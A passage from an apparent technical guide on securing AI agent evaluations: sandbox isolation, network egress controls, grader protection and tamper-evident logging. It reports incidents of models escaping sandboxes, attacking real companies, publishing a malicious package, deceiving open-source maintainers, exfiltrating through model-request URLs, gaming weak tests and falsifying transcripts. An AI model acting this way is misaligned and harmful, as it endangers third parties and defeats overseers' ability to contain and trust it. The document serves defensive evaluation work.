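Their own results mostly support this. When the attacker could read the grading code, passes through weak tests rose from 10% to 20% of completed attacks, while passes from all other causes stayed at 5–6%. In that study, the code mainly helped the attacker find faults in the tests, and outside reviewers could use it to find the same faults. This is a good reason to publish early, so that the tests can be repaired before anyone relies on the scores.

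Keeping hidden data secret offers less protection where the code makes the answers obvious. One DeepSWE task asked the agent to let a networking library carry several streams over one connection. The tests expected outcomes such as an error or a blocked call, which the attacker could infer from the task and the grading code. The attacker passed by submitting code that simply reported those outcomes, so secrecy did not help. Houlamy and colleagues think that hiding the test program would have made this attack harder but still possible, and that the task needs stricter tests.

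Many graders rely on more than two secrets. An operator with such a grader could let outside reviewers examine the code in confidence, fix the problems they find, and then publish the code. Someone should also search the code for answers before it is released, because a comment in one of SplitBench's graders gave away the solution to the chess task.

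## Choosing and configuring the sandbox

Containers, the usual sandboxes for AI agents, share the host machine's *kernel*, the core of its operating system. Code that takes over the kernel controls the whole machine. Programs send the kernel requests, called *system calls*, whenever they open a file, start another program or send data. An operator's main choice about a sandbox is which kernel will handle the agent's system calls.

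### What a container shares with its host

A container gives a group of programs its own files, list of running processes and view of the network. An agent can be the administrator, or *root*, inside a container without seeing any of the host's files. But its system calls still go to the host's kernel, which also serves every other container on the machine. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, compared five products for running AI-written code on one server. They saw the host's kernel version from inside the one product based on ordinary containers, and a different kernel from inside the other four.

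Operators can restrict which system calls a container may make, but the host's kernel has to enforce the restriction. According to gVisor's documentation, the contained program therefore remains "only one system call away from host compromise". gVisor is an alternative to ordinary containers, so its developers have an interest in this argument. Anthropic takes a milder view in its Claude Code documentation, accepting a shared kernel for some threat models and recommending gVisor or a separate virtual machine for the rest.

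An escape also affects more than the run it started in. Microsoft warns that an attacker who controls the host can read the credentials stored there, tamper with the container software and move into other containers. In an evaluation, those containers may hold other agents' runs or the grader.

### gVisor and microVMs

gVisor's *Security Model* gives the project's purpose as extra defense against untrusted code that exploits kernel bugs. Its main component, the Sentry, is an ordinary program that does the work of a kernel. The Sentry handles the agent's system calls itself and gVisor's developers stress that it does not pass them through to the host, although it makes some host calls of its own. An exploit written for the Linux kernel therefore runs into gVisor's code instead.

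A *microVM* is a lightweight virtual machine with its own kernel. A *hypervisor*, the software that runs virtual machines, uses processor features to separate it from the host. Kata Containers uses microVMs to give each sandbox a dedicated kernel, as Agent Sandbox's *Kata Containers Isolation* explains. Firecracker, another microVM system, underlies Nitro Sandboxes from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Nitro Sandboxes appeared in AWS's news roundup of 16 November 2026, so they have a short public record. Docker, the company best known for containers, also runs its sandboxes for coding agents in microVMs, according to its *Isolation layers*.

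The last column shows how many kinds of system call Andronchik and Lokhmakov saw each type of sandbox make to the host during two fixed workloads.

| Sandbox | Where the agent's system calls go | What would have to fail for the agent to reach the host | Kinds of host system call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The host's kernel | The host's kernel, the container software or its configuration | 57–62 |
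| gVisor | A substitute kernel that runs as a program on the host | gVisor's kernel, and then the host's kernel or the limits that gVisor itself runs under | 33–41 |
| MicroVM | The microVM's own kernel | That kernel, and then the hypervisor or the host programs that exchange data with the microVM | 5–25 |

The last column supports the general ranking, but products of the same type differ a lot. Andronchik and Lokhmakov also checked 14 kernel features that past exploits had relied on. Programs could reach 11 of them in the ordinary container, 5 under gVisor, 7 in a Firecracker product, and 11 and 12 in the other two microVM products. Most of these features belong to the microVM's own kernel, so a high count there does not mean the host is equally exposed. Because products vary this much, an operator should still examine the specific product and its settings.

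A lack of known flaws is also weak evidence that a sandbox is secure. One of the microVM engines had no published vulnerabilities, but it had no public program of fuzzing (automated testing with malformed inputs) and no academic study. Andronchik and Lokhmakov treat its security record as unmeasured.

Agents are already good at exploiting weak containers. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, report that Claude Mythos Preview escaped at least once in every task of SandboxEscapeBench, which uses containers with known weaknesses added deliberately. The result provides little evidence about well-configured, fully patched containers and none about microVMs, because escapes from virtual machines were out of scope. Still, Marchand and colleagues advise developers to treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default.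 They also cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends a hypervisor as the minimum, with a restricted container inside it.

### Hawk's two isolation levels

METR runs its evaluations on Hawk, a platform that other organisations can also install. Hawk uses Kubernetes, a system for running containers across a group of machines. An operator submits a set of tasks, and a program named the runner calls the model and manages the sandboxes from outside them. METR's *Isolation Levels* describes two settings, strict and standard, and recommends strict for any evaluation that can run under it. Standard is the default, but the operator of the installation can change this.

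| Control | Standard | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | Usually the host's | Nitro Sandbox or gVisor, or Kata on request |
| Powers of root | The usual set for a container | Six powers, mostly over users, files and processes |
| Gaining further privileges | Possible | Blocked |
| Who decides network access | The author of the task | The operator who submits the set |
| Root user and writable system files | Allowed | Allowed unless the operator turns them off |
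| Fresh sandbox for each attempt | Yes | Yes |

Even at the standard level, Hawk refuses containers with full access to the host, and it keeps the host's files, devices and container controls out of the sandbox. The biggest difference between levels is the kernel. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* warns that a container defined by a task's author usually has no kernel boundary at the standard level, while Hawk's default container may use gVisor. Operators therefore have to check each sandbox's final settings to know which kernel it uses.

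Strict doesn't stop the agent from running as root or make the system files read-only, because these common restrictions would break most tasks. Running without root can also weaken an evaluation slightly. Inspect normally installs its tools as root so that the agent cannot read them, but without root it installs them under the agent's own account. This matters only if the test depends on hiding the tools.

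#### Refusing to start

If Hawk cannot apply one of the strict controls, it does not run the task and reports the setting responsible. This happens, for example, when the installation has no hardened runtime, METR's term for gVisor, Kata and Nitro Sandboxes. This fail-closed design prevents operators from learning only after an incident that a protection was never on.

The Strict level does not guarantee a particular runtime, however. An installation that normally uses Nitro Sandboxes runs some tasks under gVisor instead, including tasks that need a shared storage volume or are too large for a Nitro Sandbox. The log records the reason. Two tasks at the same level may have different boundaries, so an operator who reports the level should also report the runtime.

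#### Stopping a task from loosening its own isolation

Benchmark authors usually write the sandbox settings for their tasks, and an operator who borrows hundreds of tasks is unlikely to read every file. At the strict level, Hawk overwrites any container privileges set in a task's files and rejects any task configured for internet access that the operator has not granted. The operator can raise the level for one task within a set but cannot lower it, so a task that needs the standard level has to go in a separate set.

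When the operator gives a task its own isolation settings, those settings replace most of the set-wide ones for that task. If the set-wide settings ban root and the task's own settings do not repeat the ban, the task runs with root allowed.

The runner is harder to secure because it executes the task's Python code, which could try to bypass the runner's checks. Hawk therefore has the Kubernetes cluster check each sandbox again before creating it. The cluster rejects privileged containers, access to the host's files and any new setting that Hawk's developers have not reviewed. METR acknowledges that these checks do not enforce everything in "strict"; for example, malicious code in the runner could still change its own network rules. The guarantee holds for a task's sandbox settings, but operators should still review Python code from outside before running it.

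Hawk does not test its own boundary before a run. METR advises starting with a small run and checking what the sandbox may reach. Inside gVisor, testers should count an escape only if the agent reached the host, because some dangerous-looking controls that appear to be open are imitations with no effect on the host.

### The costs of stronger isolation

None of Hawk's hardened runtimes can give a task access to a graphics processor (GPU). At the strict level, Hawk rejects a task that needs one unless the operator makes an exception, in which case the part that uses the GPU runs in an ordinary container. Root's six remaining powers in that container act on the host's kernel. METR suggests compensating with no internet access, closer monitoring, human approval of actions or dedicated machines. Machine-learning research tasks often need GPUs, so a laboratory may have to use its weakest boundary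 for some of its most capable agents.

By default, 32-bit programs do not run in Hawk's Nitro Sandboxes, and they never run in its Kata microVMs. Tools that build their own sandbox, such as Chromium in its normal configuration, also fail on Nitro. METR recommends gVisor for tasks that need them. Some databases cannot use a fast method of reading and writing files, and a debugger can attach only to programs it started.

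MicroVMs have fixed resources as well. A container can often use idle processor time, but a Nitro Sandbox gets only what its task requests. If the task requests neither processor time nor memory, the sandbox usually gets half a processor and 2 GiB of memory. Its disk holds 10 GiB unless the task specifies another size. Kata microVMs limit data transfer as well as memory, and Hawk's version shuts one down after about 8 GiB has moved in and out, including command output and copied files.

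The largest slowdown METR reports is in starting programs. On half a processor, a loop that started programs one after another reached about 410 starts a second on Kata's open network setting and about 35 on its most restricted one. Both settings use the same microVM, so the figures do not show how Kata compares with an ordinary container. The restricted setting is slower because it records each program before letting it start. The gap shrinks when programs start in parallel. Eight loops reached a combined 360 or so starts a second on the open setting and 190 on the restricted one, and with 64 loops there was no difference. A long build that runs one small command at a time could therefore miss its deadline on the restricted setting, though a highly parallel build might not slow down at all.

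These limits can change scores. An agent may fail a web task because its browser would not start, or a programming task because the build ran out of time. METR warns that when Hawk starts a Nitro Sandbox without a network card, the microVM can have up to one fewer processor and 128 MiB less memory, so results from before and after that change are not directly comparable. Operators can catch most such problems by running each task's known solution in the new sandbox, and they should keep the runtime and resources the same for every agent they compare.

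### Matching the sandbox to the risk

The right boundary depends on what the agent can do and what it could reach if it escaped. The table gives a reasonable starting point for three kinds of evaluation.

| Evaluation | Sandbox | Host machines | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding test | gVisor, or a restricted and patched container for tasks that fail under it | Shared between runs of the same evaluation | No answers or valuable credentials on the host |
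| Cyber evaluation | A microVM for each run, with a restricted container inside | Used only for cyber evaluations | No internet access unless the task requires it, and staff who can stop the run |
| Evaluation with reduced safeguards | The same as for a cyber evaluation | Used only for that evaluation | Human approval of risky actions, and network limits that the agent cannot change from inside the microVM |

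An ordinary container is defensible for a coding test, although the National Cyber Security Centre's advice would rule it out. gVisor takes little effort to try. The hypothetical company with 200 coding tasks could run its known solutions under gVisor, keep gVisor for every task whose solution still passes, and use ordinary containers only for the rest. Far fewer runs would then use the host's kernel directly.

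Cyber evaluations test the same skills that an agent would need to escape its sandbox. Marchand and colleagues therefore put each vulnerable container inside a virtual machine, so that an agent that escaped the container was still shut off from the host. Each run should have its own virtual machine, because a shared one does not separate the runs inside it. In July, OpenAI's agents gained root access to the machine hosting their containers.

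When evaluators turn off a model's safeguards, the sandbox has to stop actions that the model would otherwise have refused or its filters would have blocked. But a sandbox cannot determine whether an action through a permitted route is acceptable. For high-risk runs, METR recommends that a person review the agent's tool calls as they happen and be able to end the run. METR also treats keys for models with safeguards turned off as sensitive, along with keys for unreleased models, and keeps them behind internal barriers.

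### Limiting what an escape would gain

Running agents on separate machines limits the damage if the sandbox boundary fails. Hawk runs its Nitro Sandboxes on their own group of machines, but METR's *Security* notes that programs with root access on those machines still process data from the microVMs. A flaw in one of these programs could let an agent escape its microVM. Machines that run agents should therefore not also run graders, score stores or company services.

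Short-lived environments keep the files an agent leaves behind from affecting the next run. Hawk creates a new sandbox, disk and set of network rules for each attempt and destroys them afterwards. It also rejects settings that would delay a sandbox's shutdown by more than 30 seconds. Destroying the sandbox does not clean a compromised host or a shared service. For example, ExploitGym's message board survived from run to run because it was on the package mirror.

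Patching has to cover the host's kernel, the container software and the sandbox product. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that isolation engine projects generally had fixes ready on the day they disclosed a flaw, but some products took more than a year to adopt new versions. The default self-hosted setup of one microVM product had used the same Firecracker version for 399 days. An operator who buys a sandbox should ask which engine version it runs and who updates it. Patches don't protect against undiscovered flaws, which is another reason to keep anything valuable off the host.

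Credentials are usually the most valuable thing an agent could find. In Hawk, the runner makes all calls to the model, and the sandbox contains neither a model key nor the address of the service that handles the calls. METR also gives sandboxes no cloud credentials. Hawk rejects an Inspect setting that would run the agent's commands directly in the runner, where they could read its credentials. The runner may hold the access token of the person who launched the run, so METR advises administrators to use a separate account for everyday work or to hold administrator rights only briefly.

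In March 2026, outside attackers, rather than agents under evaluation, stole one of METR's model keys, as METR (2026) reported in August. A researcher was running agents on a personal cloud server, and a flaw in the server's web application silently turned off the login. The attackers got the key by asking an agent on the server for it. Over three weeks they used about $600,000 worth of credits, which the model's developer had given METR for free. Staff did not notice because they were accustomed to very heavy usage, and METR had no way to set a spending limit on the key. The key gave access only to public models, and METR believes the attackers saw no sensitive information. It has since shortened the lifetime of its credentials and added spending alerts where it can.

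### Why the grader still needs its own protection

A stronger sandbox does not fix a grader that relies on files the agent can change. For example, if a harness reads its verdict from a report in the agent's sandbox, the agent can alter that report without escaping, so moving the sandbox from a container to a microVM does not help.

Hawk lets a task's author put the scorer, reference solution or hidden tests in a separate container with no network connection, which the runner can still reach. This protects those files from the agent, but no isolation level can reveal whether the scorer relies on results that the agent's code could have written.

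The sandbox and the grader can be improved independently. Houlamy and colleagues note that microVMs could replace Docker in SplitBench without changing the grading design. The switch would be worthwhile for high-risk evaluations, because an agent that escaped its Docker container could reach the trusted grader and the expected answers on the host.

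## Controlling what the agent can reach on the network

An agent can harm outsiders without escaping its sandbox if the operator has given it a network connection, as happened at AISI. Traffic that leaves a sandbox is called *egress*, and an egress policy specifies where it may go. The policy also affects scores, since an agent that cannot install a package or read documentation may fail a task it could otherwise do.

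### Four policies

| Policy | Tasks it suits | Effect on the measurement | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No network | Self-contained tasks, most grading, and cyber evaluations by default | Easy to repeat, but may understate what the agent could do with ordinary resources | The model connection, tools on the provider's servers, configuration mistakes |
| Frozen local copies | Coding and data tasks whose needs the author can list | Every agent gets the same versions, but nothing the author failed to anticipate | The server that holds the copies, if there is one |
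| Permitted hosts behind an egress proxy | Tasks that need a few outside services | Closer to ordinary work, but the hosts' content changes and some programs fail behind a proxy | Whatever those hosts let a visitor do |
| Open internet | Tasks about the live web that no copy can replace | Most realistic, but hard to repeat and with published answers in reach | Anyone with a system on the internet |

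#### No network

Hawk, METR's evaluation platform, denies network access by default. According to METR, an unconfigured sandbox can reach only the cluster's name server and the other containers in its own run.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic (2026) asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to use the same default. The sandbox should connect only to the model's API, the keys should stay outside it, and the operator should verify this before every evaluation.

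Cutting off the network can cause failures unrelated to the agent's ability. When a strict task needs no network, a Hawk microVM has no network card. As a result, its clock can drift, and a server inside it works only on certain local addresses.

#### Frozen local copies

The simplest way to supply packages or data is to put them in the sandbox's image before the run. The agent then has no shared server to attack and cannot download a later release that contains the answer. METR recommends this approach for large datasets and model weights.

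The author has to predict which packages agents will need. Testing with the known solution is not enough, because a capable agent may use a different library. Logs of package requests from earlier runs give a better list. If the collection is too large for an image, the operator needs a package mirror.

#### Permitted hosts behind an egress proxy

At Hawk's strict level, an operator can permit named hosts. In the usual arrangement, a request passes through these steps:

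1. The operator lists each host by its exact name. Hawk refuses wildcards such as "every address under example.com".
2. A program in the sandbox sends its request to a proxy outside the sandbox, which Hawk runs for that attempt.
3. The proxy checks the request's host, method and path against the operator's rules. The method states what kind of action the request asks for, such as reading a page or submitting data.
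4. The proxy looks up the host's address itself and refuses private addresses, so a permitted name cannot lead to the operator's internal systems.
5. The proxy opens its own encrypted connection to the host, forwards the request and logs it.

Some programs don't work with this arrangement. Java clients and ssh may ignore the proxy settings and fail to reach any host by name, while a browser with its own certificate store cannot open encrypted pages. These failures are inconvenient but safe, because the programs lose access rather than bypass the proxy. Some other sandboxes rely on programs to use a proxy and leave a direct route open, so operators should confirm that traffic can leave only through the proxy.

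An agent can seem weak because a host it needs is missing from the allowlist. METR warns that this appears as failed connections inside the run, not as an error from Hawk. Downloads from Hugging Face, for example, need other hosts besides the main site. Operators should check for refused connections before comparing scores.

#### Open internet

Giving a Hawk sandbox full internet access usually removes the proxy, along with its request log and limits on request methods. One microVM option keeps a proxy that logs each connection's host, port and data volume. Hawk still blocks access to the cloud provider's internal services and other runs' sandboxes.

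All of this traffic leaves from one public address, according to METR. Outside sites therefore cannot tell runs apart by address, and a site that blocks one misbehaving agent may block every other run too. That could lower the scores of agents that did nothing wrong.

### A permitted host is not a permitted purpose

A task may need GitHub only to download a library, but GitHub also lets users create accounts, post messages and publish code. Houlamy and colleagues describe this as a gap between the destinations the policy controls and the particular operations the task needs. Docker warns that agents could send data out through user-generated content on a broadly permitted domain. Some requests can also pass through a permitted domain to reach a forbidden one.

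Permitted services can also connect runs that are supposed to be independent. In the AISI incident, one agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge. The messages included instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI's agents had done something similar on an internal package mirror. File storage at a model provider creates the same risk if runs share an account.

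The agent can also attack a service it is permitted to reach, as OpenAI's agents did. GitLab (2026), which sells software for developers, points out that an agent that takes over a permitted host gains access to everything that host can reach.

### Narrowing what a permitted host allows

#### Read-only access

If the operator names a host without specifying anything more, Hawk's proxy accepts only requests that use one of three HTTP methods meant for reading and carry almost no data. It makes an exception for three large code-hosting sites so that agents can copy repositories from them, but it still blocks attempts to publish changes.

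Read-only access lets an agent install packages but not upload them in the normal way. It does not stop every leak, because an agent can put data in a request's address or headers. Some sites also change something when they receive a request that should only read. Hawk's Kata microVMs can use a different proxy that allows uploads to a permitted package index, so operators need to know which proxy a sandbox uses.

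#### Request-level filtering

Operators can also write rules for particular methods and paths, which comes much closer to allowing access only for a specific purpose. For example, a rule can let the agent copy repositories from one GitHub organisation and block the rest of the site.

The proxy has to decrypt traffic to apply such rules, so it sees everything the agent sends and becomes part of the trusted computing base. SplitBench's proxy avoids decrypting traffic by checking only destinations, and Houlamy and colleagues name request-level filtering as a possible improvement. Detailed rules are also easy to get wrong. Hawk tries them in order and treats paths as case-sensitive, so a request may miss the rule meant to catch it and match a broader one.

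#### Separate credentials for each run

Runs that share a login can pass data to each other through anything that login can write to. Each run should have its own login, with read access only to what the task needs. The service should also reject anonymous writes, which OpenAI's rebuilt mirror accepted.

Hawk's proxy can hold a credential and add it to permitted requests, so the operator doesn't have to put it in the sandbox. The operator still has to choose the permitted paths carefully, because a page that repeats the request's headers would reveal the credential to the agent. Adding the credential this way also doesn't limit the agent to one account, since METR notes that a key the agent obtained elsewhere could still reach the host in another part of the request.

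#### No route onward from the mirror

A package mirror that fetches missing packages on demand connects agents to the internet even when it works as designed. A safer arrangement uses two machines. One downloads approved packages from the internet on a schedule, and the other serves them to sandboxes and has no internet access. Agents should have no way to send requests to the first machine. The second doesn't need to support uploads, user accounts or add-ons, which leaves less software to attack.

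An egress proxy needs its own internet connection, but an operator can limit the damage if an agent takes over the proxy. SplitBench's firewall rules keep even a compromised proxy from contacting the host machine or private networks.

The hypothetical company whose 1,000 runs share one mirror could remove its worst exposure by building the common packages into its task images. It could serve the remaining packages from a small read-only server created for each run and destroyed afterwards. If a few tasks still needed outside hosts, the company could allow those hosts for those tasks alone.

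### Paths that sandbox rules miss

#### Tools on the provider's servers

Many model providers offer web search, code execution and connections to outside services as part of their API. These tools run on the provider's machines, so their traffic bypasses the sandbox's proxy. An agent in a sandbox with no network access can still search the web if the provider's search tool is turned on. METR advises operators to treat turning on such a tool as granting network access.

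SplitBench turns provider-hosted tools off by default. It sends the agent's model requests through a relay that forwards only requests for the model's output, so the agent also can't reach the provider's file storage. The relay adds the API key, so the agent never has one.

Hawk can reject requests that use these tools, but only if its administrator has turned the restriction on, the whole set of tasks runs at the strict level, and the set uses restricted credentials. A strict task in a standard set gets no protection, because every task in the set shares one access token. The list of permitted hosts does not limit these tools, because the provider's servers can reach the whole internet.

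#### The connection to the model

An agent program that runs inside the sandbox needs a connection to its model, and that connection can be a way out even when web search is off. In August 2026, the AI company Prime Intellect described such a case in *Uncovering a universal offline sandbox escape*. Its researchers were preparing an experiment on monitors that watch agents during a run. They removed a code word from a software repository, turned off web access, and asked agents to recover the word. They expected every model to fail, but in one run GPT-5.6 Sol Pro submitted the right answer.

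A request to the model can include the address of a remote file, which the provider's server then fetches. The sandbox's rules allowed requests to the model without checking the addresses in them. The agent used this weakness to read public pages, and the researchers found no sign that it had accessed anything else.

Agents can exploit this only if they can write their own model requests. Hawk removes this direct route by making all model calls from outside the sandbox, but operators still have to control which tools and remote files those calls may use.

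#### Inference servers

An operator who hosts a model runs an *inference server*, which receives requests and returns the model's output. Many of these servers also fetch images or other media from addresses in the requests. An agent could use this feature to reach the internet, and also the operator's own network, since the server may have access to internal systems that the sandbox cannot reach. Prime Intellect found several vulnerable servers and reported the flaws, which the developers have since fixed.

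| Software | Protection | Available from version |
|---|---|---|
| verifiers, Prime Intellect's evaluation framework | Applies the sandbox's host rules to provider web search and to remote files in model requests | 0.3.1 |
| Inspect and Inspect SWE | Similar checks | 0.3.255 and 0.2.70 |
| TensorRT LLM | Remote fetching off by default | 1.3.0rc15 |
| NVIDIA Dynamo | Remote fetching off by default | 1.4.0 |
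| SGLang | Optional list of permitted media hosts | 0.5.18 |
| vLLM | Optional list of permitted media hosts | 0.11.0 |

SGLang and vLLM users have to set up the list themselves, so updating is not enough. Prime Intellect recommends protecting servers used only for internal training as well as public ones.

### AISI's deliberate internet access

AISI's July 2026 evaluation compared two simulated networks by testing seven models on them in 122 runs. AISI had turned off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity. AISI says it allowed internet access because a capable human attacker would have it and because the agents needed to download tools. It could have provided the tools through frozen copies or a few permitted hosts instead.

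Of the 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs, or about one in five. The runs were not independent, because some agents reused what others had left on GitHub, and most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent. The rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would take such actions in isolation.

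The agent made a sustained attempt to place malicious code in an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, and when somebody challenged its proposal, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also sent files and messages to real people, some containing malicious code, and planted instructions for other AI systems to find. AISI's investigation found no resulting harm, but AISI acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

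Traffic to Tor, a network that hides where internet connections come from, triggered the alert on 28 July. The agent had used Tor to get around some of GitHub's network restrictions. Staff began reviewing its activity within minutes and found the malicious proposal. They stopped all related evaluations and, within an hour of the alert, had ended every run and isolated the machines. The behavior had begun on 25 July, three days before the alert. An agent that used only ordinary connections might have gone unnoticed for longer, because AISI's general security monitoring was not designed to follow what agents did in an evaluation.

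AISI identified several contributing factors besides the internet access and the faulty task prompts. The agents pursued a hard task persistently, and nobody had told them not to deceive real people or target them online. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

AISI has since begun adding to its cyber evaluations the detailed network controls it already used in all its others. Staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation. AISI is also introducing monitoring that can block actions during a run, and more checks that tasks are solvable as intended. In its October follow-up, AISI (2026) argues that the environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

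### Anthropic's accidental internet access

After OpenAI disclosed its incident in July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cyber evaluation runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The evaluations ran in environments built by a partner, Irregular. The prompts described everything as a simulation without internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

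In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach a fictional company and attacked a real one whose website had the same name. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In every run, the model eventually recognised that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one that belonged to a security company. The model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. It had reasoned early on that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. Read-only access to PyPI would have blocked the upload.

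In the third case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic sees this as a hopeful sign but cautions that three uncontrolled incidents cannot establish that newer models behave better.

The review missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says staff found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The same partner had built all four evaluations with the same mistake, which neither company noticed for about six months.

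In July, Anthropic considered the incidents more an operational failure than an alignment failure. By the end of August, it also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. It had relied mainly on the environment's configuration to contain the models. Now a classifier can block an attempt to escape or to use unexpected internet access, end the task and alert a person.

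Anthropic also now advises that prompts state the boundary as an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as a claim that the agent has no access. Such a claim becomes false when the configuration fails, and it gives the agent a reason to treat real systems as simulated.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes less severe cases from evaluations and everyday internal use. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to bypass limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic reports that the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. *Anthropic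 Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

These cases also show why a filter has to check each request. A shortened link appears to lead to one site but redirects to another. An egress proxy can refuse the second request if it comes from the sandbox, but the request doesn't pass through the proxy if the provider's server follows the link. Read-only access would block most form submissions, but not every misuse of a site.

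### Realism, harm and simulated internets

The case for open internet access is strongest in cyber evaluations. Real attackers can use the internet, so an offline test may understate what a model could help them do, and a developer might then release the model with too few safeguards. Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh this realism against the risks.

The loss appears small for ordinary coding, since agents passed about as many tasks under SplitBench's network limits as under the original harnesses. That is weak evidence about hacking, where finding information and infrastructure may be part of the skill. An evaluator could measure the difference without putting anyone outside the test at risk by running the same cyber tasks first without a network and then with frozen copies of tools and documentation. If scores rise, the offline result was too low.

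Open access also puts people who never agreed to take part at risk for the sake of a better estimate. The open-source maintainer and the owners of the 15 systems had no say in the tests that affected them. It seems reasonable to require evaluators to show that an important question cannot be answered any other way, and that they can stop a run before it does harm. When a test of its unreleased models needs the internet, Anthropic now works with outside evaluators to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop runs that go out of bounds.

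A *simulated internet* is a compromise between full internet access and none. The operator builds imitation websites, package registries and users on a closed network, so the agent can search, publish and deceive without affecting real people. The imitation takes work to build and is never complete, so an agent may fail a task because a site is missing, or may notice that the environment is artificial.

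A version that is easier to build has a language model invent the result of each action. Anthropic used this method to test a model it had deliberately trained in environments that allowed cheating. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated companies, while several publicly available models did not misbehave to the same degree. The method is useful for studying what a model will try to do, but it gives weak evidence of hacking ability because an attack that works on an invented server may fail on a real one.

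Simulation can reproduce at least some of the behavior seen on the real internet. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated AISI's evaluation and found that the model again often decided, for invalid reasons, that its human targets were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said attacking would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly. The researchers therefore recommend that evaluators treat such attacks as important evidence of alignment failures, even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

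A simulated internet needs to be reliably isolated from the real one, because an agent that believes everything is fictional may attack any real system it can reach. As a second precaution, scenario authors can use domain names reserved for testing, which nobody can register, and check that fictional companies don't share a name with real ones.

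## Keeping records and scores that reveal tampering

When an agent gets past a sandbox or a network rule, investigators depend on records to work out what it did and whether its score is genuine. The agent may be able to rewrite some of those records.

### Records inside and outside the agent's reach

The table starts with the records an agent controls most.

| Record | Where its content comes from | What a reviewer can learn from it |
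|---|---|---|
| Logs and files in the sandbox | Programs the agent can alter | What the agent left behind, though it may have edited or deleted some of it |
| Transcript | The model's messages, plus tool output from the sandbox | What the agent said it was doing and what output the harness received |
| Model connection log | A relay or runner outside the sandbox | Which model and settings the run used, and whether the transcript lacks any messages |
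| Proxy log | The egress proxy | Which hosts the sandbox contacted, when, and how much data it sent |
| Host log | The machine or hypervisor that runs the sandbox | When the sandbox started or restarted, and which images and files it received |
| Grader record | The trusted grader | Which submission and tests the grader used, and how it reached the verdict |

Zheng and colleagues point out that a transcript alone doesn't show which files the harness put in the sandbox, how it assembled the grader's input, or where the score came from. A proxy log can show that data left the sandbox, but not why the agent sent it.

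Reviewers can check one record against another. If the transcript shows an agent reading a local file while the proxy log shows an upload from the same sandbox, at least one of the records is incomplete or false. To make such comparisons, reviewers need a run identifier and a time for each action. The transcripts that OpenAI gave METR and Redwood had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct the action times, and checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls.

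An outside record is reliable only while the agent cannot control the machine that makes it. OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's monitoring sensors in July, so it seems wise to copy records promptly to a separate machine.

### Falsified transcripts

Agents in the ExploitGym runs falsified parts of at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated (about 7%), so those parts did not match what had happened. All the cases the investigators found were small tests that were easy to spot.

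The true number is probably higher, because the AI classifier that searched the transcripts missed several cases, including one by the agent that started the main message board. The investigators acknowledge that successful large-scale falsification might leave no sign in a transcript. They think it unlikely that this happened, because they would then expect to see some attempts of intermediate sophistication, and they found none.

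More agents wanted to alter their transcripts than succeeded. At least 20% clearly wanted to, and looser criteria put the figure at about 50%. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool an automated grader, not people. Agents could falsify new entries, but the investigators found no case of an agent removing earlier ones. Some agents edited log files inside their own containers, although others realised these were not the copies that mattered.

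Keeping the transcript outside the sandbox therefore protected existing entries, but it did not guarantee that new ones were true, because the harness still relied on the agents' environment to report what each command did. To catch a false entry, an operator needs a second record whose information comes from outside that environment.

### How a hash chain reveals a change

A *hash* is a short fingerprint computed from data. With a sound hash function, changing the data changes the hash, and finding other data with the same hash is impractical. In a *hash chain*, each record contains the hash of the record before it. The hashes in this example are invented and shortened.

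| Record | Content | Hash of the previous record | Hash of this record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grader version 4 started | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | 9 of 12 tests passed | 7c1e | b04a |
| 3 | Verdict: fail | b04a | e95d |

If someone changes record 2 to "12 of 12 tests passed", its hash becomes, say, 31f8, but record 3 still contains the old hash, b04a. Anyone who recomputes the hashes will find the mismatch.

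An attacker who can rewrite the whole log can hide a change to a record. The attacker changes record 3 to "Verdict: pass", replaces the hash b04a with 31f8 and computes a new final hash, 52c6. The chain is consistent again, and only someone who kept the original final hash, e95d, can tell that it has changed.

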